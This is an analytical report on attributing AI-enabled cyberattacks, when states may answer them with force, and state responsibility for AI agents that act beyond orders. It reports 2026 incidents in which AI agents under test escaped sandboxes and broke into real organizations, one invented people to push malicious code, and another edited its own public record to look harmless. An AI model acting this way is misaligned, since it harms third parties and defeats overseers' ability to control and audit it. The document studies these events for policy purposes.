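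Investigators can reconstruct an attack quickly and still not know who was behind it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to cut its analysis from days to hours, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew which passwords the intruder had touched and which activity was a decoy, but it still could not tell which model carried out the attack, or whether it was a commercial service or an open-weight model running on the intruder's own machines.

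### Evidence in AI companies' logs

OpenAI, which had discovered the incident internally, said publicly the following week that the models were its own, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. A victim relying on traces in its own network might have spent months looking for a foreign intelligence service.

A company that runs a model for customers can hold evidence that no victim has. Its logs may include the hacker's instructions, the language they were written in, the time of each request, and the hacker's account and payment details. They can also show which targets the hacker chose and which the model found by itself. In the worked example, logs that were five times more likely if State A was responsible than if it was not would raise the probability from 87.5% to about 97%, as long as they were independent of the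 evidence from the malware.

Hackers can also forge some of this evidence. They can steal an account, buy access through a reseller or type their instructions in another language. At best, investigators can identify a customer from the logs, and they still have to connect that customer to a government. The accused state may also distrust records from a company based in the accusing country, particularly if it can't examine the originals.

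Egan and Nie stress that Anthropic caught the Chinese campaign of 2025 only because the hackers used its platform. Open-weight models leave no platform logs, and the US government can't count on Chinese developers to cooperate. A government preparing an attack grave enough to provoke a military response would have good reason to use an open-weight model. Logs are therefore more likely to identify careless hackers, or AI agents that escape from a company's own tests, than to identify a state that has planned for an investigation.

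Egan and Nie say the United States also has no systematic way to tell whether AI played a part in an attack. They propose a review board that would employ full-time experts, have the power to demand records from companies, and publish its findings. It would succeed the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents from 2022 until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. An independent board could make an attribution more believable to other governments, since its members would have less to gain from a particular answer than the officials who want to strike. But its investigations would probably take months, so its findings would usually come too late for a decision about self-defense.

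## Whether faster attribution makes force more or less likely

In the best-known cases, governments took weeks or months to name the attacker, but AI is speeding up the technical part of that work. A government that could name an attacker during the attack might use force more often, because force could still stop the attack. But faster attribution might also make the use of force rarer, because fewer states would risk attacking if they expected to be identified quickly.

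How often states use force in reply depends on the number of grave attacks and the share that victims answer with force. If there were ten grave attacks in some period and victims answered 10% of them with force, there would be one strike on average. Faster attribution that raised the share to 30% would make strikes rarer only if it also prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks.

### The case that speed leads to more force

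Suppose AI agents switch off sixty substations and keep breaking back in as crews restore the power. On the second day, investigators identify State A as the attacker. A strike on the hackers' control center might still end the blackout, so the victim's government can present the strike as self-defense instead of revenge.

The public would also still be angry if attribution came soon after an attack. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. Only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for military strikes, and anger explained the link between the attacks and that support. If such anger fades, an early attribution reaches ministers when the pressure to strike is greatest. Slow attribution has given governments time to calm down. Seven months passed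 between WannaCry and its formal attribution, long enough for English hospitals to recover.

### The case that speed leads to less force

An attacker has more reason to fear a strike if it expects the victim to name it on the second day. If the chance of exposure while the victim could still lawfully strike rises from 10% to 50%, the attacker's expected losses from a strike rise fivefold, other things being equal.

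Early attribution also lets the victim try milder responses, such as calling State A's leaders, threatening sanctions or disrupting the hackers' servers, while these might still end the attack.

Finally, better attribution should mean that governments blame the wrong state less often, but faster attribution reduces mistakes only if officials use the time they save to keep checking. Suppose investigators are 80% sure after one day, 90% sure after four and 97% sure after twenty, and AI makes them five times faster. A government that waits until investigators are 97% sure now gets its answer on the fourth day, perhaps before the attack ends. A government that acts on the first answer gets it within five hours but is still wrong one time in five.

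The 1998 intrusions that American officials wrongly blamed on Iraq show the danger of attributing attacks quickly. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, before it found the teenagers who were responsible.

### Why delay weakens a claim of self-defense

O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, explains that defensive force must target the source of the attack. A state that can't identify the attacker therefore can't lawfully use force, even when nothing milder would stop the attack. Faster attribution removes that obstacle, but force must still be a last resort.

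The law treats an attack in progress differently from one that has ended. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that during an attack there is a strong presumption that peaceful means are inadequate. The victim may also take some time to respond, for instance while it works out who attacked. The presumption suits an invasion better than a cyberattack, which engineers can sometimes end by cutting a connection.

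If a state uses force after an attack is over and no other is foreseeable, it must do so within a reasonable time, or the force becomes a reprisal. The law sets no deadline, but the delay of months in the Nicaragua case was too long. Yoram Dinstein is more permissive and would allow some reprisals meant to deter further attacks.

A cyberattack can end long before its effects do. If AI agents switch off sixty substations in ten seconds and then leave, the attack is over by the time investigators name State A an hour later, even if the blackout lasts five days. Olivier Corten, whom Roscini quotes, says that force must be aimed "at behaviour that is still current". On that view, a continuing blackout would not be enough to justify force. Bombing the hackers' offices would not restore the power either.

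A delay in attribution matters less if the attacker is likely to strike again, because lawyers generally accept that a state may use force to prevent another attack. A state that took seven months to identify its attacker could still argue that force was necessary if the attacks recurred every few weeks. Faster attribution therefore adds most to the legal case for force when a one-off attack lasts for days.

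Faster attribution could also make it harder for a state to defend using force long after an attack. If governments can usually identify an attacker within two days, a government that waits six months can no longer justify the delay by the time it needed to investigate.

### How better attribution can weaken deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that making victims better at identifying attackers does not always deter attacks.

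The model has one defender and one or more potential attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all the evidence about whether an attack happened and who did it. The signal can be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker.

The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty attacker, and hitting an innocent one leaves it 1 unit worse off than hitting the guilty one. It therefore retaliates when the benefit exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent. If the benefit is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty.

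Each attacker's behavior also affects the others. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender is more likely to blame North Korea for any given attack. Russia then faces less suspicion and can attack more safely.

In the model, some improvements always strengthen deterrence, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without getting worse at identifying the attackers. Two other kinds of improvement can backfire.

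The first is detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and misses a third of each country's attacks. It then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against the Saudis, who then attack whenever they can. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, evidence against Israel also becomes too weak to justify retaliation. Iran ends up never retaliating, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

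The second is refining evidence that was already good enough to trigger retaliation. Suppose the United States often retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials now suspect a false alarm and retaliate less often, so North Korea attacks more.

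Baliga and colleagues measure success mainly by how often attacks occur. The table also shows the rate of retaliation their numbers imply, as a share of all rounds.

| | Attacks | Retaliation | Retaliation against an innocent country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, before | 43% | 29% | 6% |
| Iran, after detecting more attacks | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| United States, before | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| United States, after finding the code | 33% | 19% | 6% |

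In both examples, deterrence weakens but the defender retaliates less. Better attribution can therefore weaken deterrence without leading to more military responses.

The model does not include speed, because the defender sees one signal and then decides. But speed could affect two things the model does include. If early attribution lets the defender stop an attack in progress with a strike, retaliation becomes more valuable to the defender, which in the model always reduces attacks. If early attribution is less reliable, it may identify the wrong attacker more often, which can weaken deterrence.

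In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it, because a defender unsure who attacked may choose the weaker weapon. If early attribution makes sanctions or a small cyber operation more attractive, it could therefore prevent a missile strike in one crisis but encourage attacks later.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a policy essay by the same three scholars, recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and restraint when it isn't. A government that followed this advice would treat a fast but doubtful attribution as a reason to wait.

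### What experiments show about time and certainty

*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) comes closest to testing the effect of attribution speed. Members of the public read descriptions of attacks that differed in method, damage, certainty about the attacker and timing of attribution. Uncertainty and long delays before discovery both reduced support for retaliation. Support fell similarly when the attacks were physical but equally covert, which suggests that delay and uncertainty matter more than whether the attack is a cyberattack. This supports the view that faster attribution would increase pressure to use force.

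They also found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, which seems to conflict with the finding that only lethal attacks produce strong calls for military strikes. The two studies may have measured different things, since people can want retaliation without wanting a military strike.

Jardine, Porter and Shandler, in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. In a typical pair, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies were 70% certain that China was responsible or 40% certain that Britain was. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, and doubt reduced support more when the suspect was an ally. Faster attribution might therefore add little pressure for force if most people already assume that a rival is guilty.

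An attacker can deny responsibility even when the victim is certain who attacked it. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) studied how US military cadets reacted to attacks that a state could deny because it used hackers or proxy groups. The cadets were more likely to favor escalation after these attacks than after attacks the state couldn't deny, but they chose less intense responses. If this holds for officials, a state that exposes an attacker quickly but still faces a denial might be more likely to respond, though less harshly.

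None of these experiments tested the leaders who would order a strike. They also measured only how victims react, so they can't show whether faster attribution would discourage attackers.

### AI advice on whether force is necessary

A government that knows who attacked it still has to judge whether it needs to use force. Roscini thinks AI could help by forecasting whether milder measures would work, how much damage a strike would do and whether the attacker will attack again. American courts already use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a similar system might predict another attack by a state.

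Such a forecast would matter most after the first attack had ended, because the legal case for force would then depend on the next one. But errors in the forecast would add to errors in attribution. If officials were 95% sure that State A was responsible, and the AI forecast was an 80% chance that whoever was responsible would attack again, the chance that State A was responsible and would attack again would be only 76%, assuming the two judgments were independent.

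There are good reasons to distrust the 80% figure. Courts have records of many defendants, but states have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in very different circumstances. An AI system might also mistake unusual network activity for the start of an attack, or an enemy might deceive it with forged internet addresses. Officials short of time may simply approve what it recommends.

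Roscini also doubts that programmers can turn ideas such as "reasonable" and "excessive" into code. An unexplained estimate that an attack is 90% likely would not establish necessity, because the International Court of Justice treats necessity as a strict and objective requirement. Officials would at least need to know what the estimate was based on.

Better forecasts could also tempt governments to strike earlier. Some scholars have argued that if AI can predict attacks, the law should allow force before an attack is imminent. Roscini rejects this because a probable attack may not happen and an early warning leaves more time for peaceful alternatives. Roscini would keep limits on the speed of decisions about force and ensure that a person could always interrupt an AI-enabled response.

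### Automated replies

If attackers use AI agents, defenders will want to respond just as quickly. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum from August, lets vetted American companies carry out cyber operations, under government control, against foreign criminal groups. It permits automation to streamline the program, but officials must review and approve every operation in writing. The program's directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force.

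The memorandum therefore doesn't authorize automatic retaliation, and its classified annex may add further limits. It doesn't cover responses to attacks by states. But officials must assume that a foreign group is not part of a government, or wholly under its direction, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. An operation against supposed criminals could thus hit hackers working for a state, and that state might see the operation as an American attack.

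Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, proposes that governments approve some defensive actions in advance, such as blocking connections or isolating a computer. Defensive AI could then take these steps almost instantly, but entering another country's systems would still require government authorization. This limit is sensible because isolating one's own server by mistake may interrupt a service, while an automatic counterattack on the wrong country could start a conflict. O'Meara notes that the need to identify the attacker is an obstacle to any automated defense that goes beyond protecting one's own systems, and advises states to limit their first response until they understand the full threat.

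Automatic blocking could also make force less likely. If it ended the attack within minutes, the victim would have little left to stop by force, even if it identified the attacker quickly.

### When each effect should dominate

Faster attribution is most likely to lead to force when an attack is killing people and will continue for days, and engineers cannot stop it. The legal case and public pressure then both favor a strike, and a government has less time to reconsider. If the attack is brief and isolated, faster attribution should mostly lead to faster sanctions, because a strike would still prevent little.

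Faster attribution deters attackers only if they know about it. Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is, but a government that keeps a new method secret can identify an attacker sooner without discouraging anyone from attacking. Faster attribution could therefore make force more likely at first and less likely later, once other states had seen it work.

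Governments can try to shorten that period by advertising their ability to identify attackers. In 2012, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them and hold them accountable. The attack on Sony Pictures came two years later. The warning may have deterred other attacks, but there would be no record of them.

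## Responsibility for AI agents that do more than intended

Even a fast and correct attribution may show only whose AI agent carried out an attack, not whether anyone ordered it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British government's AISI disclosed that models under test had targeted real organizations that no person had chosen. None of these incidents came close to any state's declared threshold for using force. But a military agent built to attack power grids could also attack a target that no person had chosen.

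### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions found in that search. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January.

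Meta confirmed a case of its own on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google did not confirm its case until September 18, although the company that ran the tests had told the AI labs in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison (2026) quotes, Google had not thought the intrusions warranted disclosure, because its model did no harm and stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

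One victim was the Australian government. An OpenAI agent entered its Medicare statistics portal in June, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026).

The table summarizes the cases. The figures for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and those for the British case from AISI's *Incident Report*. Meta was still investigating when it confirmed its case, so its row has gaps.

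| Tester | Date in 2026 | What the agents reached | Time until the source came to light | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Dozens of servers at Hugging Face | About ten days | Limited private data and passwords taken |
| OpenAI | June | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Months | Non-public files accessed |
| Anthropic (four cases) | From January | Several organizations, and 15 systems that ran a malicious program | Up to about seven months | User data and passwords taken, records deleted |
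| Meta | — | One company | — | — |
| Google | May | Three companies | About two months | None, according to Google |
| AISI | July 25–28 | People and a software project on GitHub | Less than four days | None found |

Containment failed in the companies' cases, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused.

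The same testing contractor, Irregular, was involved in the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google and in another at OpenAI. A victim that traced intrusions to four American companies within a few months might have suspected a coordinated campaign, even though the common cause was Irregular's mistakes.

### When a military runs the agent

Suppose State A's military is testing an agent on a simulated power grid. Without orders from anyone in State A, the agent reaches State B's real grid and switches off sixty substations, and forty people die in the blackout.

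The International Law Commission, a UN body, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is the state's own conduct. Under Article 7, this remains true when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it is acting in an official capacity. In 1914, Mexican officers demanded money from a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and killed him when they did not get it. A claims commission later held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their rank and the means the army had given them.

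Article 7 is an awkward fit for AI agents because it covers people and institutions that disobey orders, not software. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army's research center, treats such agents as tools. On that view, State B would not need Article 7 to hold State A responsible, because State A's soldiers launched the agent as part of their duties and the launch led to the blackout. Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, reached the same result in 2026, relying partly on Article 7. Under either approach, State A can't escape responsibility by proving that the agent went beyond its instructions.

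AISI's case is the closest real example. AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Dunton notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). Its agents' actions therefore probably count as Britain's conduct, even though American companies built the models. Britain may still not have broken any international rule, because the harm was far too small to count as force and Britain denies that violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace is a separate breach.

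### When a contractor runs it

Responsibility is less certain if State A hired a company to run the agent. Under Article 8, it depends on whether State A instructed, directed or controlled the company's conduct. The International Court of Justice reads "control" strictly. In the Nicaragua case, it found that the United States was not responsible for the contras' abuses because the United States had not effectively controlled the operations in which they occurred.

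Under the commission's commentary on Article 8, a state's responsibility for a contractor that exceeds its instructions depends on whether the unauthorized act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If State A paid a company to plant sabotage tools in State B's grid, a blackout that came too early would be incidental. If State A had paid the company only to study published maps of the grid, an agent that broke into the grid would clearly have gone beyond the mission.

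The invented dam case lies between these two, because the state ordered the hackers only to map the dam's network, but their AI agent opened the gates. Exploring a live control system from inside carries an obvious risk of triggering equipment by accident, so the state should probably be responsible. The argument is stronger if the state's officers controlled the operation as it ran, because under the commentary the state would then be responsible even if the hackers had ignored particular instructions.

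The White House allows some American companies to attack foreign criminal groups. The United States would usually be responsible for these attacks, since officials approve each operation.

### When a private lab runs it

If the agent belonged to a private lab in State A and nobody in the government had asked for the test, the lab's conduct would not be attributable to State A, even if the government regulated the lab or bought its models. By the same reasoning, the United States was not responsible for OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal unless it had directed the test. An Australian inquiry questioned the company itself, which admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

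State A may still have broken a duty of its own. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The Court said every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. This obligation grew into a standard that lawyers call due diligence. A state must take the reasonable steps open to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to prevent all harm.

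Germany and the Netherlands think the duty of due diligence binds states in cyberspace. Britain and Israel doubt that it does, and the UN expert groups have listed it only as a voluntary norm.

The word "knowingly" is also a problem, because State A can't stop an agent it hasn't heard about, and a lab might take months to find or report the intrusion. A government could even benefit from not knowing. One answer is that knowing about the general risk should be enough, and since the summer of 2026 no government with a large AI lab can plausibly deny knowing that agents under test may attack third parties. But the *Tallinn Manual* rejects a general duty to take preventive measures against operations that are merely possible.

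A second, stricter set of articles by the International Law Commission, on hazardous activities, would require states to authorize such activities in advance, assess the risks and notify other affected states of an emergency without delay. These articles cover activities whose physical consequences may cross a border, such as running a chemical plant. It is unclear whether they could cover a lab that tests hacking agents.

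If State A failed in its duty of due diligence, State B could demand compensation and take countermeasures. But that failure would not make the lab's accident an armed attack by State A. To justify using force, State B would have to claim self-defense against the lab itself, which Germany's position might allow and Brazil's would not. Governments that accept such claims usually also require the host state to be unwilling or unable to stop the attack. State A could presumably order a lab to switch off its computers within hours, so it may not meet this condition.

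A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterward. Students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the Court held that the seizure became Iran's act only after Iran's leaders approved it and decided to keep the hostages. If State A learned that a lab's agent was keeping State B's power grid offline and chose to let it continue, State A might become responsible in the same way.

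### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

Suppose again that State A's military ran the agent. Under the commission's general rule, a state's intention matters only if the obligation it broke makes intention an element. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* finds no such element in the ban on force. It concludes that a state breaks the ban if its agent causes grave enough effects, even if they result from a programming error or an interaction nobody foresaw.

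Marques would judge AI-enabled operations by their effects, what caused those effects and what the state could reasonably have foreseen. Operators often can't reconstruct why a model acted as it did, so a test based on intention might depend on information that doesn't exist. Under Marques's test, a state that released an agent without adequate testing or supervision would be responsible for the predictable results. It might not be responsible if an outsider had manipulated the agent in some unprecedented way. The test might also have excused the first military whose agent escaped, which the Australian paper's approach would not. The incidents of 2026 have since made such escapes foreseeable, so the two approaches now differ less.

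Marques cites the Nicaragua judgment as support for ignoring intentions, but the judgment does not clearly support this. Its passage on scale and effects does not discuss intentions, and elsewhere the Court said it knew too little about the circumstances and "possible motivations" of certain border incursions to decide easily whether they were an armed attack.

The Oil Platforms judgment gives intention more weight. The Court said that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also said the United States had not shown that a mine that struck another tanker was laid with "the specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels. An agent sent out to find any weak system resembles that missile, while an agent that escapes from a test is not aimed at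 anyone in the real world.

William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, objected that self-defense has never required such an intention and that requiring it would encourage indiscriminate attacks. In that passage, the Court may have been asking only whether Iran had attacked the United States or had endangered shipping generally during its war with Iraq, not whether an accident can be an armed attack. The Court also did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defense.

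The *Tallinn Manual* discusses a case close to State A's, in which one state's spying unexpectedly does serious damage to another's infrastructure. Most of its experts thought that intention did not affect whether this was an armed attack, but they warned that a forcible response would be hard to justify under the test of necessity.

The effects-based view is better for deciding whether State A broke the law and must pay compensation, because otherwise the state that supervised its agents least might have the best excuse. Intention matters more when State B decides whether to use force, because it is evidence of what State A will do next.

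### Mistake as an excuse

The commission's articles on state responsibility list six circumstances that excuse otherwise illegal conduct, and mistake is not one of them. The closest to mistake is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. A storm that blows a military aircraft across a border could qualify. An escaped AI agent probably would not, because a state can't use this excuse if it accepted the risk or its own conduct caused the situation.

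Courts have had little chance to test the point in grave cases. In July 1988, during fighting in the Persian Gulf, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter. Iran sued, but the two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid the victims' families without admitting liability.

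State B, in turn, could mistake the blackout for the start of a war and bomb State A. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, the question would be whether State B reasonably believed it was under attack. The International Court of Justice was stricter in the Oil Platforms case, where it said that its test of necessity leaves no room for a "measure of discretion". If it applied that standard here, State B's claim of self-defense might fail even if its belief was honest.

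### Force after the agent has stopped

If State A has shut the agent down and no further attack is likely, force would prevent nothing. If the attack was an accident, State A presumably wants it to end too, so State B could ask for its help, an option it would lack in a deliberate attack. This might stop the attack when a missile strike could not. If State A had lost control of the agent, it could consent to State B's engineers disabling the agent, which would make their work lawful. Force could become necessary if the agent kept killing people and State A could not stop it and refused help.

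State A would also owe State B full reparation and, if the circumstances called for them, assurances that the accident would not happen again. State A could give such assurances sincerely and still be wrong. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt part of its internal systems after its agents' activity caused an outage, and then resumed testing. If OpenAI had promised on July 8 that the problem was solved, it would have been mistaken, because its agents were inside Hugging Face within days of the restart.

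Replacing the model might not be enough either. Anthropic simulated its most worrying incident, which involved its model Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, but if State A offered only to switch to a newer model, State B could reasonably ask for more.

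### Why State B may not believe the explanation

After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". A rival government would probably be harder to convince, because a state that attacked on purpose would have good reason to call the attack an accident.

Suppose State B initially sees a 10% chance that the blackout was an accident. If 95% of states that had caused one by accident would say so, but half of deliberate attackers would say the same, the claim raises the chance to only about 17%. Suppose State A also hands over the agent's logs and lets State B's experts watch the shutdown. If 80% of states that had caused a blackout by accident would do all this, but only 5% of deliberate attackers would, the chance rises from 10% to 64%. The figures are invented, but they show why an explanation that requires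 State A to give something up is stronger evidence than a denial.

Speed also matters, because a confession looks less like an excuse if it arrives before State B has accused anyone. If State A took as long to come forward as OpenAI did after Hugging Face's announcement, a five-day blackout would be over before State B heard from State A. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could carry such a message much sooner, if someone in State A knew what to report.

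On March 9, 2022, an unarmed Indian missile landed in Pakistan. Two days later, after Pakistan made the incident public, India said that a technical malfunction had caused an accidental launch. India did not grant Pakistan's demand for a joint investigation, but Pakistan did not respond with force. India later dismissed three air force officers. The missile hurt nobody, so the case is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed rival would react to forty deaths.

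An early explanation can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. If State A revised its account like this during a crisis, State B might take the correction as proof that State A had lied.

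Logs might not settle the matter. In AISI's case, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler therefore suggests that organizations consider keeping independent logs that nobody can alter. State A might also hesitate to share the logs, because they could reveal the security weaknesses its military relies on. State B's experts could watch one copy of the agent stop without knowing whether others were still running.

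An outside investigator could help with some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to examine their cases. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. State A could invite experts from a neutral country, but it would have to admit them to a secret military program within days.

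## How governments responded to the most damaging cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have broken machines, cut off power and cost companies billions of dollars. As far as is publicly known, no government has responded to one with military force unless it was already at war. France observed in 2019, in a statement quoted by CCDCOE, that no state had classified a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack. That still appears to be true as of December 2026.

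Some states have killed hackers in wars they were already fighting. An American drone strike killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker for the Islamic State, in Syria in 2015. In 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers used.

Some politicians have described cyberattacks as war. Costa Rica's president said in May 2022 that his country was at war with a ransomware gang. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, told Euronews (2026) in October that Poland was in a digital war with Russia. Such remarks have no legal effect by themselves, and Poland formally responded to Russia's cyberattacks by supporting sanctions.

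The table lists the cases that came nearest to the declared thresholds.

| Attack | Damage | Nearest criterion | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges, by outside estimates | Physical destruction | Repairs; no claim of self-defense |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016 | More than 230,000 people without power for up to six hours; part of Kyiv for about one hour | Infrastructure failure | European sanctions and American criminal charges in 2020 |
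| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns | Death and destruction, had it gone further | American sanctions and criminal charges |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide, by a White House estimate | Economic damage | Sanctions and criminal charges |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems | Infrastructure failure | Joint public condemnation |
| Albania, 2022 | Government online services | Infrastructure failure | Albania broke off relations with Iran; American sanctions |
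| Poland's energy system, 2025 | Controllers at about 30 wind and solar sites; one turbine stopped | Infrastructure failure | Sanctions and a new cybersecurity law |

### Machines that broke or nearly broke

Stuxnet is the clearest case of a cyberattack destroying equipment outside a war. The malware changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. The United States and Israel probably built it, though neither has admitted this. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, and some thought the damage was grave enough to make it an armed attack.

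Iran's government did not claim self-defense in response to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged its centrifuges. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded in November 2010 that enemies had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Between 2011 and 2013, Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic until customers couldn't log in. Some American officials took this as revenge for Stuxnet, but Iran never said it was. Self-defense would have been an awkward argument anyway, because the damage was over before Iran understood it, and by complaining formally Iran would have shown the attackers how well the malware had worked.

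The Saudi attack could have been much worse than Stuxnet, because the hackers had reached the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Those controllers tripped twice, probably because of mistakes in the hackers' code, and nobody was hurt. The United States later sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the malware and charged one of its employees. Saudi Arabia does not seem to have publicly accused Russia. A near miss like this one meets almost none of the criteria states have declared for using force.

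### Blackouts, lost services and lost money

The two Ukrainian blackouts were too short to meet most of the criteria for infrastructure failure. They are also weak evidence of how governments respond in peacetime, because Russia had occupied Crimea and was backing an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) attributes the 2015 blackout to Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group. In October 2022 Sandworm timed another attack on the grid to coincide with a mass missile strike, according to Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026). By then Ukraine was fighting a full-scale war, so it did not have to decide whether the cyberattack alone justified force.

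The Viasat attack began about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It was aimed at Ukrainian communications but also disabled modems in countries at peace with Russia. In Germany, operators lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating power, so the attack only inconvenienced Germany, which joined its allies in condemning Russia.

The NotPetya malware was a test case for the economic criterion. It spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain, which lost more than €200 million in sales. Even France, the government most open to counting financial losses, did not count those from NotPetya when it published its position two years later. This may be partly because the losses were spread across many countries, and no single economy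 outside Ukraine came close to paralysis.

Albania came closest to invoking NATO's Article 5. Iranian hackers had spent about 14 months inside its government networks before they wiped files and took public services offline in July 2022. Prime Minister Edi Rama later told Politico that Albania had considered asking its allies to invoke the article but decided against it. Rama instead broke off relations with Iran, a severe diplomatic step, and gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. Within days, the hackers attacked again, hitting computers used by Albania's border police.

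### The attack on Poland

On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). AP describes them as apparently unprecedented among NATO and EU members in *Poland faced a surge in cyberattacks in 2025*.

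At the farms, the hackers used factory-set passwords to log in to controllers and loaded corrupted software, which made the devices restart endlessly. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the malware before it could wipe the computers.

The hackers did more at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. There they stopped a steam turbine and the equipment that prepared the plant's water. Staff reacted quickly and the heating stayed on. The details became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

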